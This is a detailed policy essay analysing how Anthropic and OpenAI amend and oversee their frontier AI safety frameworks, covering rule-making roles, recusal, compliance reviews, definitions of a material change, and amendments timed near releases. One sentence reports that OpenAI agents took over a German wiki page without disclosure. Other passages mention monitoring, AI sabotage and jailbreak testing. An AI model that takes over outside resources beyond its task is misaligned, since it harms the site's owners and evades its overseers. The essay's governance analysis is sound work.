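|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | CEO and RSO propose the text, and the board approves it | Leadership decides, after SAG's review |
| Judging whether a model falls under it | CEO and RSO | SAG assesses, and leadership decides |
| Proposing to change it | CEO and RSO | Mostly not stated |

Anthropic concentrates these roles more heavily in its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The RSO interprets the policy, proposes updates to it, approves decisions to develop or release models, and checks major contracts against the policy. The RSO also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether that work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. Together with the CEO, the RSO makes the "ultimate determination" of whether a risk assessment is adequate.

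Anthropic's CEO is Dario Amodei. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, took over as RSO from Sam McCandlish in October 2024 and was probably still in the post in late 2026. All three are co-founders. Kaplan's two jobs conflict, because he rules on whether a model is too risky and also helps lead the research that produces it. Other people contribute to the policy's text. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0.

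OpenAI spreads the work more widely. Besides advising on releases, SAG approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. It can also recommend changes to the framework when research on less mature risks produces enough evidence. But OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG's chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs, and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a CEO who disliked SAG's advice could have a different group within a year.

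Sam Altman is OpenAI's CEO, and Zico Kolter chairs the SSC. OpenAI doesn't name SAG's members in the framework. In August 2026 a spokesperson told Constantin that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

OpenAI has moved both toward and away from separating these roles. When it created the SSC in May 2024, Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024), so the CEO was helping to oversee his own decisions. The company made the committee independent four months later. But the 2023 Preparedness Framework made a specialist Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the document and sending SAG regular recommendations for changes, and the 2025 version doesn't give any team that job.

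### Why combined roles might favor loosening

Executives may be biased toward weak rules because strict ones make it harder to meet release dates and budgets. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". When such measures prevent a catastrophe, nobody can see that they did, and nobody gets a bonus for it. A weak rule could hurt executives too, for example by damaging their reputations or exposing them to a lawsuit over their own duty of oversight, but those losses are less certain and come later.

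Executives have sometimes accepted such costs voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is good evidence that the CEO doesn't always choose speed, but weaker evidence about how executives amend the policy, because it didn't require an amendment.

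A safety framework mostly sets minimums, so executives can be more careful than it requires without amending it. Anthropic notes in the RSP, for example, that its commitments about competitors don't preclude extra caution. Executives who want to be less careful have to amend the text or find a way around it. Amendments would therefore tend to loosen the policy even if executives had no bias towards loosening it, so counting amendments can't settle whether they have that bias.

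Executives also see the evidence first. Anthropic's CEO and RSO approve a Risk Report before the board and the trustees receive it. If they determine that a model in internal use poses much greater risks than any the company has publicly analyzed, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. During that time, they could propose an amendment knowing which model it would help. The public wouldn't know, and the directors would know only if someone had told them.

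OpenAI moved much faster with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, disclosed that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities. It's hard to ask for faster disclosure. But the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which left OpenAI to decide what was adequate. OpenAI set stricter requirements, found that some of Astra's training and testing met them, and kept many other tasks paused. The new requirements probably made the work safer, but OpenAI's announcement of them mentioned neither SAG nor the SSC, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone independent of management agreed that they were enough.

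The last part of the argument is that outsiders can't check the executives' reasons. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", because it sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. For example, in October it retired a goal on finding jailbreaks after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The result may be sound, but Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and announced the pass.

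Sometimes outsiders don't know there is something to check. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. Outside scrutiny does work in some cases, as when METR publicly questioned Anthropic's reading of its research threshold. But METR had a published report to work from, and no company has to publish the internal memo that argues for an amendment.

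This matters more when the rules are vague, because a more flexible rule gives more power to the person who interprets it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 version, accepts that it is hard to specify exact safeguards in advance, but points out that general wording makes the procedure very important, and that the procedure amounted to little more than the CEO and RSO deciding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says flexibility is the fundamental design principle of the 2026 rewrite.

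The three claims about executives are mostly true, and they make bias likely but don't prove it. Anthropic's managers also proposed version 3.2, which gave the trustees more power to examine management's own reports.

### What would be lost by separating the roles

The best argument for the present arrangement is that these executives know the most about the risk. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated research, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A committee that didn't work with the models every day would probably have done worse. A separate rule-maker could also be biased toward keeping useless rules, perhaps for years, because they wouldn't burden it.

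Executives know more about the company's models than the board does. This is a strong argument for letting them propose amendments, but a weaker one for letting them decide what the rules mean. A drug company also knows more about its new drug than the regulator does, so the regulator demands the data. A board could similarly ask for the test results behind a proposed amendment, including results for unreleased models.

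Defenders can also reply that directors and staff are free to object. Anthropic must send employees' criticisms of each Risk Report to the board and the trustees, but it has no such duty for draft amendments. The directors could therefore approve an amendment without learning that the company's own researchers thought it was a mistake.

### Three lines of defense

Banks and many other large companies separate these roles through "three lines of defense". The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks, such as loan officers. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set limits and check that the lenders keep to them. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the board.

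Anthropic's RSO belongs to both of the first two lines, because the RSO approves releases and also oversees compliance with the policy that restricts them. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the RSP, but doesn't say who conducts them or who sees the results.

OpenAI has more of a second line, partly provided by SAG. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews to ensure that its risk managers follow the rules. The separation is incomplete, because leadership appoints SAG and the legal department also oversees changes to the framework. Neither company gives internal auditors a stated role in its safety framework, though either may well have auditors for its accounts.

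The second line would be the most useful for amendments. Risk staff who were not responsible for delivering a release could send the board their own view of each proposed change. Auditors could check afterwards whether the directors had seen the same evidence as the executives.

### Recusal

Neither company's safety framework requires executives to stay out of decisions in which they have a personal stake. Dario Amodei can propose an amendment as Anthropic's CEO and then vote on it as a director. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also has a vote.

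Anthropic is far stricter about the outsiders who review its Risk Reports, excluding anyone who has a financial interest in the company or a family member, romantic partner or housemate who works there. It couldn't apply that standard to its own executives, who own stock, but it could adopt a narrower rule. If the two Amodeis stayed out of votes on amendments, directors elected by the Trust would be a majority of those voting, even with one of their four seats empty. The CEO could still give the other directors his reasons before leaving the room.

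### Outside compliance review

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept to the RSP's "main procedural commitments". The reviewer could check, for example, whether

- Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time,
- at least 200 employees received the unredacted versions,
- the trustees approved the outside reviewers, and
- the board approved each amendment.

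The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes". If the RSO read a threshold too leniently and then followed every step that applied under that reading, Anthropic would pass.

The RSP doesn't require Anthropic to publish the results of its compliance reviews, and it sets no standard for the reviewer's independence. Anthropic first committed to these reviews in October 2024, so at least one, and probably two, should have taken place by late 2026. It doesn't appear to have published any results. The most detailed public account of its compliance is still its own disclosure of four shortfalls in October 2024. Anthropic deserves credit for that disclosure, but it doesn't replace an outsider's findings.

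OpenAI makes no comparable promise. Under the Preparedness Framework, outside experts may test its models and safeguards in some cases, but nobody outside the company has to check whether it followed its procedure. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI assesses itself at least once a year. If it finds that it has departed from the European code, it must write and carry out a plan to fix the problem, but it doesn't commit to publishing the plan.

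### Staff reports

Employees are often the first people outside the executive team to notice a breach. When they report one, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect them from retaliation. The company doesn't have to tell the public about a confirmed breach, even one that involves a material safety risk.

The RSO normally receives these reports, so Anthropic requires complaints about the RSO to also reach at least one member of the board. On a literal reading, that member could be the CEO, the other person who approves releases. The RSP has no equivalent rule for complaints about the CEO. Anthropic's internal reporting policy may close both gaps, but the simplest fix would be to name a director who isn't an executive to receive these complaints.

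OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework "or about its implementation", which is broader than Anthropic's wording. OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible violations, but the framework doesn't require anyone to pass the reports to the board, though the SSC can demand them if it knows about them.

These channels do little to stop a bad amendment. If Anthropic's CEO and RSO propose weakening a safeguard and the board properly approves the change, there is no noncompliance to report. An employee who objects would have to persuade colleagues, approach a director or speak publicly.

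## What counts as a material change

A change to a safety framework is material if it is important enough to trigger extra duties. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, the company has to present an update to two boards and publish its reasons only if the update is material. Whoever decides that an edit isn't material therefore exempts it from both requirements.

### How the rules use the word

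Four sets of rules use "material" to decide when a developer has to do something more, and none of them defines it.

| Rules | What has to be material | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | An update | Present it to both boards, and publish it with a justification within 30 days |
| California's SB 53 | A modification | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
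| New York's RAISE Act | A modification | The same, from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Damage to the framework's adequacy, or to the company's adherence to it | Reassess the framework |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework and a justification. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same duty in New York, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

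Both states require a framework to explain how the developer decides that it has changed a model enough to need new disclosures, but neither requires the same explanation for changes to the framework itself. OpenAI's document similarly gives examples of what would make the company update its report on a model, such as further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, but no examples of what would make it update the framework.

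New York is most likely to define the term, because the RAISE Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. Until the office uses that power, a court might look at how the same laws use the word elsewhere, but those uses differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that large developers may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about their compliance with their frameworks, and ZwillGen describes the same ban in California. There, "materially" refers to whether a statement would mislead someone on a point that matters. The New York State Senate text also excludes harm to which a model "did not materially contribute", where the word refers to how much the model contributed to the harm.

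The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mostly avoids the problem. For "any update", however small, a company that has signed the code must record how and why it changed the framework. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. An update is confirmed when it receives the last approval that the company's own procedures require. OpenAI's public document names no approver, so outsiders can't tell when those five days begin. Materiality matters only for the duty to reassess the framework early, for instance because safeguards have become "materially less effective".

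The public gets less information than the AI Office does. Companies need to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI promises to publish its justifications only for material updates, so it might explain a small edit to the AI Office but not to the public.

### Tests from securities and consumer law

US securities law has long needed a definition of "material". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a stockholder complained that TSC and the buyer had left important facts out of the document they sent stockholders before a vote on selling TSC's assets. A lower court had treated a missing fact as material if a reasonable stockholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury stockholders in trivial information. It held that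 a missing fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. Basic had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them, and stockholders who sold after the denials sued. Basic argued for a fixed rule that talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on both how probable the event is and how large its effect would be. Even early talks can be material, since a merger is about the biggest thing that can happen to a small company.

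The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, considers a claim material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. It presumes that a company's express claims are material, so it doesn't have to prove this each time.

Anthropic already uses a test close to the securities one, though for a different purpose. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats a Risk Report as significantly redacted if it leaves out information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the overall risk, so that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. With few changes, the same wording could apply to amendments.

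### A test for safety frameworks

An edit to a safety framework should count as material if it could change a decision about any model the developer has or expects soon. Securities lawyers judge materiality by what a reader would do with the information. That test works less well for a safety framework, because most of its readers have nothing to vote on or sell, and the decisions that matter are the developer's own.

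This test is fairly easy to apply. The developer lists its current models and those it expects within, say, a year. Under the EU code, companies are also expected to look 12 months ahead when they assess a framework. For each model, the developer compares what the old and new texts would require, allowing for uncertainty about the model's abilities. If the requirements could differ for even one model, the edit is material.

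The word "could" sets a lower bar than the Supreme Court accepted, but a flood of trivial disclosures is less of a danger here. Anthropic has amended its policy eight times in less than three years, and a paragraph of reasons for each amendment would not overwhelm readers. *Basic* offers a sensible limit, which is to weigh how likely an effect is against how serious it would be. A one-in-twenty chance that an edit lets a dangerous model through without safeguards should count, but not the same chance that it delays an internal memo. A developer could also borrow the FTC's presumption and treat every edit to a capability threshold as material unless it can show otherwise.

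The test for a material change should also count procedural edits, meaning changes to who makes a decision, who is told about it, or what they get to see. If Anthropic's board deleted the trustees' veto over certain Risk Reports, every threshold would stay the same, but the deletion would obviously matter. The test should cover edits that tighten the policy as well as those that loosen it, partly because people often disagree about which one an edit does.

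Here is how the test would sort some of Anthropic's edits from 2026.

| Edit | Material? |
|---|---|
| Corrections to typos and formatting | No |
| A new name for the threshold on sabotage by AI systems | No, because the definition stayed the same |
| A statement that Anthropic may consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover | No, because it could already do so |
| Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees and no longer to all with regular clearance | Yes, because fewer people may be in a position to object |
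| A Risk Report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication | Yes, because a model released in those 30 days could wait months for a full report |
| A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes |

The last of these shows that changing a verb can change what a threshold covers. Until May 2026, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" certain groups to make such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic's later Risk Report, its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. They might not have met the old one either, since it required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one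 requires only comparable damage. But a model that gives significant help without replacing an expert could meet the old threshold but not the new one. In its change log, Anthropic explains the edit only as a revision "to better track the threat model of concern".

### The threshold for automated research

Since February 2026, Anthropic has used three definitions of its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reached the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", a comparison with a fixed past period.

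Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) replaced this with the two alternatives still in the policy: models that could replace the research staff, or a doubling in the pace of progress compared with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. A footnote explains what doubling means. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A lab progressing at double the normal rate would make two years' gains in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

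Version 3.4, from July, kept this comparison and added another. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models.

Suppose a lab has always progressed at a rate of 1.0, but its researchers are running out of easy ideas. Its rate would fall to 0.5 without AI tools, but stays at 1.0 with them. The tools are doubling the lab's progress, even though a graph of its results would show a straight line.

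Under version 3.1 the lab has probably reached the threshold, because its rate of 1.0 is double the 0.5 its researchers could manage alone. Under version 3.4 it hasn't, because it would also need to double its earlier rate of 1.0 to 2.0, which is four times the researchers' rate. The table applies the doubling requirement to this lab and two others.

| Progress without AI | Progress with AI | Fastest earlier rate | Doubled under 3.1? | Doubled under 3.4? |
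|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |

Version 3.1 requires progress to be at least twice as fast as it would be without AI. Version 3.4 requires at least twice that rate or twice the fastest earlier rate, whichever is higher. The July edit therefore never makes the requirement easier to meet, and it makes it harder whenever progress without AI would have slowed.

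That could change a decision. If Anthropic has a model past this threshold and a clear lead over its competitors, the policy requires it to delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If the imagined lab had such a lead, it would have that duty in June but not in July. The question was also relevant to Anthropic itself, which judged in its Risk Report that summer, according to The Next Web, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

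Anthropic gave a respectable reason for the July edit. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress is a reason to expect more steady progress. The policy's separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work also covers part of the danger of depending on AI for half of one's research. But an edit can be material whether or not it was a good idea, and one that settles an ambiguity is material if the two readings lead to different decisions. The July edit could therefore be material even if, as a defender could argue, it only settled an ambiguity in the April text, which spoke of "even greater acceleration", a phrase that makes little sense for a lab that hasn't accelerated at all.

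The April edit was material too. Anthropic called the revision "mostly clarificatory" and didn't regard it as a significant change to the policy's substance, though it conceded that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes". Taking 1.0 as the average pace from 2018 to 2024, the imagined lab would most naturally have needed to reach 2.0 under version 3.0 and only 1.0 under version 3.1, so for this lab the April edit was a large tightening. (One could also read version 3.0 as asking what the model would have achieved in those earlier, easier years, in which case the lab might already have qualified.)

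The April edit also changed what Anthropic had to determine, from what "a model could" do in version 3.0 to what the company would "observe or expect" in version 3.1. The new wording lets Anthropic find that it has met the threshold based on what it expects of future models, which would have been hard under the February text.

Anthropic's label, "mostly clarificatory", had no effect on procedure because its board has to approve every change to the policy. Under a rule like OpenAI's, that label could have been enough to keep the same edit from going to a board committee.

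### Who should decide

OpenAI's legal department determines which updates its framework needs, so it presumably also determines which are material. Lawyers are well placed to judge whether a regulator would object to an edit, but the Safety Advisory Group would be much more likely to notice that a reworded threshold would let through a model now in training.

A good arrangement would let any one of several bodies declare that an edit is material, and none of them could overrule that declaration. Anthropic already uses this arrangement to judge whether a Risk Report is significantly redacted. At OpenAI, the legal department, the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board could each have that right.

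The directors could use this power only if they saw the edits. OpenAI would have to send all of them a marked-up copy of every change, with a sentence on why the legal department considered it minor. Directors can read a list of corrected typos in a minute. Even then, they might not use the power. Anthropic's trustees can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but The Next Web noted that they hadn't asked for one. They may have been satisfied with the report.

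Outside reviewers can also judge for themselves whether a change is material. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report before the company had finished revising the public version. It promised to publish a further review if the final text contained changes that "materially affect our opinions". It could do this because it had read the earlier text closely and would see the final one. An outside reviewer could apply the same test to amendments to a framework, and the company would have no say over which changes the reviewer found important.

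The ban on misleading statements may provide a little extra protection. In both states it covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company could violate it by describing a major loosening of its policy as a correction of wording. A prosecutor would still have to convince a court that the description was materially misleading, which again depends on the undefined word "material."

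### Small edits that add up

Suppose a lab requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge. The best model it expects soon will score 55%, so raising the threshold to 65% changes no decision. The lab later raises it to 70% when it expects a score of 62%, to 75% when it expects 68%, and to 80% when it expects 73%. Each edit passes as immaterial because the expected model was below the threshold both before and after. The lab then releases the model that scored 73% and applies only ordinary safeguards, although the original policy required stronger ones at 60%.

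The proposed test fails here because the lab compares each version only with the previous one. Anthropic's change log rule has the same limitation, since it requires the company to record "the differences from the prior draft".

Between versions 3.1 and 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic narrowed the rule for which internal models a Risk Report must cover. In April, a report had to cover any model in internal use that could pose significant new risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. By July, it had to cover an internal model only if the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceeded those of earlier models. A report therefore no longer has to cover an internal model solely because it has much more dangerous knowledge of weapons. This may be reasonable, because outsiders can't use such a model unless they steal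 it. But in the change log, Anthropic wrote only that it had refined its approach to reports on individual models and adjusted the dates that Risk Reports cover, so readers would have to compare the two versions to learn that the rule had narrowed.

The July version made another small edit to the research threshold. It changed the required trend in AI progress from one that "could lead" to even greater acceleration to one that "seems likely to lead" to it. If a lab had doubled its progress and its researchers saw a 30% chance of further acceleration, it would have met the April wording but not the July wording. The change log doesn't mention this edit either.

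Accountants have dealt with a similar problem. A company that overstated a debt by $20 more each year could dismiss each year's error as immaterial, even though the debt would be overstated by $100 after five years. In 2006 the SEC's staff told companies to measure both the error added in the current year and the total error at year-end, and to correct the accounts if either was material.

Developers could likewise compare each draft with the version in force and with an older one, such as the last version that the board reviewed in full. They need both comparisons because checking only against the version in force would miss the test score's gradual rise from 60% to 80%. Checking only against an older version could miss the change to the research threshold, where the rate that the imagined lab had to reach went from 2.0 to 1.0 and back to 2.0 in under five months, so someone who compared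 only February with July might conclude that little had happened.

The marked-up copies would take little work to produce. Anthropic has posted them for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 2.1 or the two big rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite is hard to read, so a table listing each old commitment with its replacement, if it has one, would be more useful.

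## Scheduled reviews and changes just before a release

Anthropic has published nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, at intervals of 27 to 392 days. The current policy does not specify when the company should revise it. Critics of AI developers suspect that companies time revisions around releases, changing rules that are about to become inconvenient. Two changes from spring 2025 appear to support this suspicion. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before launching its first model under that standard, and OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework the day before it released its o3 model.

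### A duty to review does not limit changes

A duty to review requires a company to look at its policy by a certain date, whereas a limit on changes stops it from altering the policy for a certain period. Greece's parliament, for example, may not revise the constitution again until five years after the last revision. A school that must review its uniform rules every June, but has no such limit, can still ban sneakers in October.

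The rules for safety frameworks resemble the school's.

| Rule | How often | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | At least once a year | Review the framework and update it "as appropriate" |
| EU code of practice | Every 12 months, or sooner if something materially undermines the framework | Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it |
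| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Every 12 months | Assess the framework and the company's adherence to it |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | "Periodically" | Assess whether the framework is still suitable and whether Google has followed it |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No date | "Continually update" the policy as Anthropic learns more |

A company could satisfy any of these with a yearly review that changes nothing, and could also amend its framework every week between reviews. The two legal duties don't apply directly to the RSP, because Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the law.

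Anthropic sets dates for some of the work around its policy, such as its Risk Reports and outside compliance reviews. In version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, it also promised to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. It moved up 52 days later, but its public updates page has no entry between May 14, 2025 and February 10, 2026, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the reconsideration had begun. Anthropic then rewrote the thresholds in version 3.0, and the current text doesn't contain the promise.

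A review date would be useful even without a limit on changes. It would give the company a normal time to amend its policy, so people would notice an amendment at any other time and ask why the company hadn't waited for the review.

### The record in days

| Framework | Version | Date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – |
| | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 |
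| | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 |
| | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 |
| | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 |
| | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 |
| | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | – |
| | 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | 263 |
| | 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | 230 |
| | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | 207 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | First version | December 18, 2023 | – |
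| | Second version | April 15, 2025 | 484 |

Google promises only a periodic review, but its record is the most regular. The dates on Google DeepMind's safety page are seven to nine months apart.

Half of Anthropic's amendments came in the 134 days after version 3.0. That is roughly what one would expect after a complete rewrite, because people find mistakes once they start using the new text, as readers did before version 3.1.

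OpenAI's April 2025 framework, by contrast, was still in force 504 days later, on September 1, 2026, when the company announced that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold. A company that never updates its framework avoids suspicion of timing changes to suit a release, but the framework goes out of date.

### RSP 2.2 and Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections meant mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 includes a security standard that lists the kinds of attackers Anthropic should be able to stop from stealing the model.

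Eight days before the launch, version 2.2 of the policy changed one footnote in that standard. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Under the new one, an insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised falls outside the standard.

| Possible thief | Explicitly excluded before May 14? | Excluded after? |
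|---|---|---|
| A junior office worker acting alone | No | No |
| A receptionist whom a foreign intelligence service is blackmailing | No | Yes |
| An expert engineer with access to the model's systems who wants to sell it | No | Yes |
| The same engineer working for a foreign intelligence service | Yes | Yes |

The engineer who wants money is the important case, because people with that much skill and access are the likeliest to succeed.

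Whether the old footnote would have delayed the launch depends on how good Anthropic's defenses against its own staff were that month. Anthropic argued in its change log that the models didn't warrant protection against these insiders, but it didn't claim to have that protection. This suggests that it lacked the protection or couldn't show that it had it, and eight days would have been too short to build defenses against expert insiders.

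Anthropic would still have had other options under the old text. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have approved interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic could also have tried to argue that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3, since it called the move a precaution and hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold. But it said it could no longer rule that out, and under the policy that was enough to require the safeguards. So the old rule would probably have led to a delay or an awkward argument about interim measures, rather than stopping the release for good.

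In explaining the change, Anthropic argued that for weapons, the danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one that works against the safeguards in general) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. The point about probability is fair, but a single thief could give the model to everyone by posting it online. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic argued more convincingly that the main threat is sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing it.

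None of these reasons appears to have been new in May 2025. Anthropic had published version 2.1 44 days earlier. That update was about which thresholds need more protection than ASL-3 provides, so Anthropic was presumably thinking about what ASL-3 covered when it drafted the update, yet it did not change the footnote. The obvious difference by May was that the standard was about to apply to a product.

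A change just before a release can also have an innocent explanation. Staff who have to certify that the company meets a standard will read it line by line, probably for the first time in months. They may find a footnote that promises more than anyone intended and ask for a correction. In that case the launch still caused the amendment, but nobody was trying to evade the standard.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its updates page and did not mention Claude Opus 4 there or in the change log. It would have been better to say that the company was about to use the standard and had found a requirement it no longer thought justified. Readers could then have judged the argument without also wondering why Anthropic had left this out.

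Anthropic's current RSP calls for much stronger protection against insiders, with measures against malicious employees "with maximal levels of access", but only at a higher threshold, once a model can automate research. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

### OpenAI's revision and o3

OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, and released o3 on April 16.

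| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A rating of medium or lower after safeguards | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

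OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of "Research Categories", for which it was still developing tests. It removed persuasion from the framework.

The new condition for release is close to the old one, though it sounds looser. Under both, OpenAI can release a dangerous model if it judges the safeguards good enough. OpenAI made a larger change to the list of areas.

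The old text would probably have allowed the release of o3. OpenAI found that the model was below High in all three of the new areas. For persuasion, OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5, released seven weeks earlier, as Medium, which the old text permitted. To be rated High, o3 would have had to be about as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country, which seems unlikely. But the new text no longer required OpenAI to check o3's persuasiveness, as the old text would have.

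OpenAI didn't treat any model as High until it launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 93 days after the revision. The rewritten rule for High models therefore made no difference to o3. OpenAI could have written it with later models in mind, but a company that expects to reach a threshold in a few months should be working out what it will do when it gets there.

OpenAI said in its announcement that it would now track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It didn't say which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet. Presumably it is the last, because propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it, although a campaign in the final days of an election would be hard to undo. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations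 of misuse.

Another of OpenAI's reasons was that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wanted tests that staff could run at that pace. The announcement names six earlier products whose safety findings OpenAI had published, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, but doesn't mention that o3 was due the next day. The timing makes sense, because OpenAI had to publish the new text before o3 came out if it wanted to judge o3 under it.

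### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's models were close to its safety policy's threshold for automating AI research, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did not change the policy, although this was an obvious time to do so if it rewrites rules just before they apply. It revised what it told investors, in three versions of its prospectus over 15 days.

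Anthropic filed the first version on October 26. Zinner, who compared the three versions, found a warning in the first that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its research "until after it has occurred". On November 2, Anthropic added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It also removed a sentence saying it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

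METR published two reports between the second and third versions. Some outsiders had already reached conclusions by then. On November 6, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and hadn't seen the confidential evidence. METR's work may have influenced Anthropic's determination, or Anthropic may have been reaching the same conclusion from the same data.

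Anthropic's own filing therefore confirms the determination. The report that Anthropic "activated" part of the policy is harder to interpret. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, attributes the report to a Financial Times article from the day before the shares began trading. In the passages Zinner quotes from the November 10 filing, Anthropic announces no new safeguards and says it is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The newspaper may have been describing the determination itself, or a further step that Anthropic took the following week.

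Either way, meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. In the RSP, Anthropic plans four kinds of work for this stage:

- ambitious research on security,
- comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for threats,
- systematic tests of whether its models have harmful aims, and
- a better internal method for finding jailbreaks.

Anthropic recorded the last of these as complete on October 6, 35 days before the determination. The threshold also triggers the outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, but it triggers a delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors.

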